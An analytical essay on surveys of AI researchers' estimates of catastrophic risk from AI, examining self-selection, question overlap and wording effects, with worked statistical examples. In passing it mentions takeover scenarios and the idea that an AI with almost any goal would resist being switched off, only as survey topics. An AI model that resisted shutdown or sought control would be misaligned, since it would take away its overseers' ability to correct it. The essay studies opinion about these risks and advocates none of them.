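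People who see AI as a tool can also worry about it a great deal. Karanam reports that in the University College London survey, nearly 25% of researchers' answers about what worried them mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. A researcher who sees AI as a tool might give extinction a low probability because the obvious danger to her is how people use AI, and a definition of instrumental convergence wouldn't necessarily change that.

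### Disagreement among people who know the concepts

Nearly all people who work on AI risk presumably know the core alignment ideas, so surveys of them are another way to separate knowledge from worry. If those ideas largely determined a person's estimate of catastrophe, the respondents' estimates should be fairly close together.

People who work on long-term AI risk disagree widely about how large the risk is. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 of them, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). The question closest to the alignment problem was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%, but the answers Bensinger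 quotes range from 2% to 96%.

The person who gave a 2% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI worked in the field and added that this answer didn't reflect doubt about AGI, which they thought about 94% likely. The person who answered 96% expected "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips".

Even insiders can misjudge how much their colleagues agree. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value because of unsolved technical safety problems. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents he could compare with that prediction (58%) gave a chance above 10% in answer to a similar question.

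Respondents' estimates also seem to have depended on where they worked. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the average estimate was about 80% at MIRI and 21% at OpenAI, though only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap seems to reflect a shared outlook among colleagues, since ignorance of the alignment problem can't explain it. People may join organisations whose views they already hold, or colleagues may persuade each other.

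In a similar survey in August 2020, 75 of 135 AI safety and governance researchers replied. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and their mean was 23%. They also estimated how likely different scenarios were to have caused such a catastrophe, assuming one had happened. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios involving misaligned AI and the rest to war, misuse and other causes. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more.

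Since their first year in the field, 69% of these researchers had lowered their estimate for the literature's best-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of world domination. The question assumed a catastrophe, so they may have come to think other causes were more likely without becoming less worried overall.

Both surveys are now old, but the disagreement has persisted. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. AI researchers' answers to AI Impacts' general extinction question in 2023 had a similar standard deviation, 23 points, although that question had no deadline.

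Average estimates in these groups are much higher than among AI researchers generally, as the learning explanation predicts. But self-selection predicts the same thing, because someone who considers catastrophe nearly impossible is unlikely to spend a career preventing it. Similarly, a survey of theologians would find a lot of belief in God without showing that studying theology produces it. Estimates within these groups also vary widely. People who know the concepts can hold almost any estimate, so a large part of the disagreement must come from something else.

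### Who answers the surveys

Self-selection also affects who replies. Bensinger warns that people's views may have influenced whether they answered him, and that respondents may have known he thought the risk was high.

AI Impacts has better evidence about its own respondents. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, argues that its 2023 median of 5% didn't arise because worried researchers were keener to take part. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if the 5% who quit were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, including them would shift the median to the current 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

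Safety researchers were probably more likely to respond, as Grace acknowledges, and a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is a generous upper limit on the share of safety researchers. If all of them had given estimates above 5%, removing them would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the original responses. People who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

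Researchers might also have answered or refused because they recognised the organisers. When Scientific American asked Grace about the criticism that her team belongs to the effective altruism movement, she said it was "probably hard to head off". In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

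Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than average. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so the lower response rate in Asia probably lowered the overall estimates slightly.

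This is a strong defence of the 2023 median. (The 2024 median of 10% is more fragile, because removing the most worried 3% of respondents would bring the median across the three extinction questions below 10%.) But selection can leave a median unchanged and still create a correlation where none existed. In a hypothetical survey sent to 1,000 researchers, 30% are worried about catastrophe, both among those who know about instrumental convergence and among those who don't. People who know the term and are worried find the survey especially interesting, so 30% of them respond, compared with 10% of everyone else.

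| | Invited | Responded |
|---|---|---|
| Know the term, worried | 60 | 18 |
| Know the term, not worried | 140 | 14 |
| Don't know the term, worried | 240 | 24 |
| Don't know the term, not worried | 560 | 56 |

Among the 112 respondents, 56% of those who know the term are worried, compared with 30% of the rest, and the correlation between knowledge and worry is about 0.24. Among everyone invited, the correlation was zero. If worried researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the others put it at 2%, the median is 2% among both respondents and invitees, so comparing medians would not reveal the effect of self-selection.

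The bias could also run the other way if sceptics who know the literature were the most eager to respond, perhaps because they were tired of hearing about it. The survey would then show a negative link where none exists, or hide a real positive one.

The first kind of bias seems more likely in Field's survey. He sent most of his invitations to NeurIPS authors and about 100 to PhD students in machine learning, but the safety researchers from his own fellowship knew the terms, were mostly worried and had a personal reason to help him. Field separated respondents by profession to reduce this problem, which helps with the group averages but not with the correlations he calculated across all respondents.

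AI Impacts' vague invitation should reduce such a bias, but even a small one could matter. In the corrected 2023 figures, 41% of researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The bias could produce this whole gap if the more worried people in the first group responded only about 1.35 times as often as their less worried colleagues, for instance at rates of 18% and 13%. None of AI Impacts' checks could rule out a difference that small.

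Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 to measure the remaining bias. The same experiment could test whether selective response explains the gap between researchers who had thought a lot and those who had thought little. That explanation would be unlikely if higher pay brought in many researchers who would otherwise have ignored the invitation and the gap stayed the same.

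## How question wording affects the link

Even if every researcher answered every survey, the questions could create a link between accepting alignment concepts and expecting catastrophe. The simplest case is when two questions partly measure the same thing.

### Overlapping questions

AI Impacts asks researchers whether Russell's argument "points at an important problem". To answer, a researcher has to consider how bad the problem's consequences would be and how likely they are. Her catastrophe estimate depends on much the same judgement of likelihood, so the two answers will tend to correlate even if no one has ever changed their estimate because of Russell's argument.

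A small overlap is enough to produce a respectable correlation. Suppose that 10% of the variation in importance ratings comes from how likely people think catastrophe is, and the other 90% from unrelated considerations, such as how interesting they find the technical problem. The correlation between the rating and that judgement is then

$$r=\sqrt{0.10}\approx 0.32$$

which is stronger than any of the 15 correlations between familiarity and belief in Field's chart. If only 60% of the variation in people's stated estimates were stable, the correlation would still be about 0.24.

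Other questions overlap with a catastrophe estimate much more, or hardly at all.

| Question | What the respondent has to judge | Overlap with a catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How familiar are you with "instrumental convergence"? | Her own knowledge | Almost none |
| Will some AI systems in 2043 "find unexpected ways to achieve goals"? | How AI systems will behave | Small |
| How hard is Russell's problem compared with other problems in AI? | Whether researchers can solve it | Moderate |
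| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | How likely and how bad the consequences are | Large |
| Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | How large the risks are | Nearly complete |

Field's main result largely avoids this problem because he compared beliefs about risk with familiarity, and knowing a term is not a judgement of risk. But his two clusters of beliefs include both "catastrophic risks are generally overstated" and "researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", so they look neater partly because he asked about the size of the risk twice.

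A survey could reduce the overlap between endorsing a concept and expecting catastrophe by leaving danger out of the question. For instance, it could ask whether a system with almost any goal would have some reason to avoid being switched off. In Gates's interviews, both arguments ended with the claim that "this is dangerous". If agreement without that claim hardly predicted people's estimates of catastrophe, but agreement with it included predicted them well, the link would come mostly from the word "dangerous".

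### Russell's name, agreement and order

AI Impacts presents its passage as the argument of Russell, a well-known researcher who wrote a leading AI textbook, so some respondents may rate it more highly than they would if a stranger had made it. Field's respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of his four texts, and he thinks readers generally preferred texts by experts. But the texts also made different arguments, so we can't tell from their ratings how much the author's identity mattered. Nobody seems to have compared answers to the AI Impacts passage with and without Russell's name.

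If Russell's name made everyone slightly more favourable to the argument, it would not affect the correlation with catastrophe estimates. But it could create a correlation if people who trust him also adopt his level of concern without considering the argument. AI Impacts could check this by including a measure of deference to scientific authority, as Luye Bao and colleagues did in their survey of 2,352 AI scientists.

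The tendency to agree with statements is a more obvious worry in Field's survey, which used an agreement scale for every belief. Field included statements both favourable and unfavourable to AI safety, which makes the problem easier to detect. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had an average correlation of −0.24 with the three statements that treat AI as controllable or the risks as overstated, and 0.13 with the two that suggest danger. If people who knew the term differed from others only in how readily they agree with statements, all five correlations should have had the same sign. If this tendency shifts all five equally, it contributes about −0.055 to each, while the content of the statements contributes about 0.185 in the direction Field expected.

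This tendency should matter less in the AI Impacts surveys, because respondents rate the importance of Russell's problem and then estimate the probability of extinction. A preference for extreme answers could matter more. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, thezvi notes that the share of respondents who put Russell's problem "among the most important problems in the field" fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023. Average probabilities for both extremely bad and extremely good outcomes also fell. thezvi suggests that researchers were giving more moderate answers generally, though the fall in the Russell figure might be noise.

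If some respondents prefer the ends of scales, they will tend to give Russell's problem the top rating and also put more probability on extreme outcomes. An analyst could test for this habit by checking whether people who endorse Russell's argument also give higher probabilities to extremely good outcomes, which the argument gives them no reason to do. Such a result would be evidence of the habit but not proof, because people who expect very powerful AI might endorse the argument and also expect extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

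The effect of question order is harder to assess. Field asked about familiarity before beliefs. Respondents who had just said they had never heard of three safety terms might feel unqualified and choose "neutral" for the statements that followed. Those who recognised all the terms might realise the survey was about AI safety and answer as they think a member of the safety community should. There is no direct evidence for either effect, and the two could push the correlation in different directions.

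AI Impacts partly randomized the order of questions in its 2023 survey. Rebutting the idea that the survey focused heavily on existential risk from the start, Grace notes that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Because the order was random, comparing the two halves' answers to the five-outcome question would show whether thinking about everyday risks first changes people's estimates. No such comparison seems to have been published.

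The three direct extinction questions come at the end of the survey, after the Russell questions. Respondents could therefore have shaped their estimates to be consistent with their earlier answers, though nobody has measured this effect.

### Whose concepts?

Field took his safety terms from two reviews of the AI safety literature and his machine learning terms from Stanford courses. The safety terms therefore measure contact with that research community as well as knowledge of its ideas. A robotics researcher may understand "reward hacking", in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward to score well, without knowing the phrase "scalable oversight". Adding the names engineers use for alignment failures would help separate people who don't know the problem from those who don't read the safety literature.

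Field's statements about beliefs came mainly from sceptics' objections. His survey therefore measures whether sceptics know the safety community's vocabulary, but not whether worried people know the sceptics' best arguments. A second list could include those arguments, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology", or Thorstad's distinction between wanting power and wanting enough of it to disempower humanity.

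If people who knew this second list gave lower catastrophe estimates, by about as much as people who knew Field's list gave higher ones, knowledge of either list would look mostly like a sign of whose work people read. Higher estimates among people who knew either list would suggest that a general interest in the future of AI matters more than any particular argument. No survey seems to have tried this, so it is unclear which result is most likely.

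Respondents may also interpret ordinary words differently. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) argues that survey designers need to understand what "risk" and "benefit" mean locally, because people's values and beliefs strongly influence how they assess risks. One of Field's respondents thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms such as fake news and rising inequality. This person could strongly agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and still put the probability of extinction at 0.1%. If people who know the safety literature tend to read "catastrophic" as "extinction" and others tend to read it as "very bad for society", a correlation between familiarity and concern partly reflects these different readings.

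### Dietterich's and van Erven's objections

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and focused on how much people should worry rather than on careful risk analysis. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

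Survey writers can't find out what researchers think about extinction without mentioning it, but mentioning it may make extinction seem more plausible.

Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The five-outcome question does include this assumption, but the three direct extinction questions don't, as their wording in Grace and colleagues shows. The assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results, because the five-outcome question produced a lower mean (9%) than any of the direct ones. The comparison is imperfect, since respondents to the five-outcome question had to divide 100% among several possibilities.

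Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI would be able to do. Grace partly agrees. In her FAQ, she lists uncertainty about what respondents mean by "extremely bad outcomes" among the survey's main weaknesses, and says that some of their written answers mentioned outcomes other than extinction.

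More specific questions might not have produced lower numbers, though, since the loss-of-control version got the highest estimates of the four. thezvi compares this result to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Van Erven presumably wanted much more detail than that version includes, and the added detail could strengthen the effect.

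Dietterich doubts that most respondents did a careful analysis before answering, and thinks funders should pay for such analyses instead. Grace largely agrees that the estimates are rough, and says they often call for more dedicated analysis. But she argues that governments have to act on guesses about AI anyway, and that the survey refutes the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

Karger and colleagues found a larger effect of wording, which supports Dietterich's doubts. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The lower estimates came from people who saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". If the same change reduced a researcher's 5% estimate by a factor of a million, it would become 1 in 20 million.

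Grace doubts that anything like this explains the 5% median. She argues that someone who thought the probability was tiny would naturally enter 0% or 1%. She also points out that researchers who had thought more about advanced AI gave somewhat higher estimates, although one might expect more thought to move them toward the tiny numbers. This second argument is less persuasive than the first, because worried people may simply think about the subject more.

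Van Erven's last complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from more urgent issues. Grace replied that the concerns "all add together" as reasons for care. This disagreement is about priorities, so better wording wouldn't settle it.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) did not ask for any probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the University College London survey that Karanam describes. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 respondents answered.

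The team sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The exact shares depend on how the coders defined the categories, and the ranking can too. The team also had separate labels for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Combining these with existential risk and alignment would give as much as 12%, more than any single category in the table, though this grouping is generous because some of the answers it includes weren't about catastrophe. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

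Even at 12%, only a minority would name catastrophe as their top worry. A year earlier, AI Impacts found that 38% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. These results are compatible because naming a top worry is different from estimating a probability. Dr Lind, for example, might give extinction a 10% chance but expect AI-generated misinformation to do serious damage within five years. If asked for her top worry, she could reasonably answer "misinformation", because it is more certain, sooner and easier for her to act on.

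At most 7.4% of the London respondents named existential risk or alignment. If the London respondents would have given the same probabilities as the AI Impacts respondents, at least four in five of those who would have given an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance or more named something else. In that case, a survey of top worries would miss most people with high estimates.

AI Impacts' own results show the same pattern, since more respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern than any other scenario on its list. thezvi finds this hard to reconcile with the respondents' extinction estimates, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should be extremely concerned about it. One explanation thezvi offers is that people think of today's AI when asked what is concerning, and of much more powerful systems when asked about the long run.

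The context of each survey may have encouraged this. AI Impacts asked about the future of AI progress. The London team was studying researchers' values and the role of the public, according to its earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The open question suggested no particular answer, but researchers answering a survey about society may think of social problems first.

The two teams criticize each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking experts for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and reveals little about their uncertainty. Grace says the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for hers. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 15% includes everyone who entered any response, while the 4% includes only people whose answers the London team kept. About 14% of those AI Impacts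 contacted reached the last question, compared with about 5% who completed the London survey. That gap is still large, perhaps partly because AI Impacts paid people and the London team didn't.

The London survey also found a link between answers that overlap little in meaning, since researchers can think AGI is inevitable without thinking it will be dangerous. Among those who thought it was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. But they were also more likely to name privacy as their main worry (5% compared with 2%), which has no obvious connection with AGI, so the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

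### False links and general shifts

Many wording effects would change researchers' estimates without creating a link. If a survey's tone adds five percentage points to everyone's estimate, or a different answer format divides every estimate by ten, the median will change but *r* will stay the same. Most of Dietterich's and van Erven's objections are about such effects, so they matter a great deal for the claim that researchers put extinction at 5% and much less for the claim that those who accept alignment concepts are more worried.

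Wording can create a false link only if it affects people's answers to both questions, or affects their estimates differently depending on whether they accept the concepts. Overlap between the questions affects both answers almost by definition, and a larger sample won't remove this effect. A preference for extreme answers or a wish to be consistent could also affect both, as could a tendency to agree if both questions use an agreement scale.

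An effect on estimates alone can also create a link if it is stronger among people who endorse the argument. In 2023, the loss-of-control wording raised the mean by 3.2 points compared with the general question. Suppose that half of respondents endorsed Russell's argument, and that the wording raised only their estimates, by 6.4 points. With a standard deviation of 26 points, this alone would produce a correlation of about

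$$\frac{6.4}{26}\times\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}\approx 0.12$$

between endorsement and estimates. If half of the 661 people who answered that version also got the Russell questions, a correlation of 0.11 would be enough for statistical significance, so an analyst could easily mistake the wording effect for a real link. Comparing the correlation with the one for the general question would help to expose the mistake, because the false part should appear only in the loss-of-control version.
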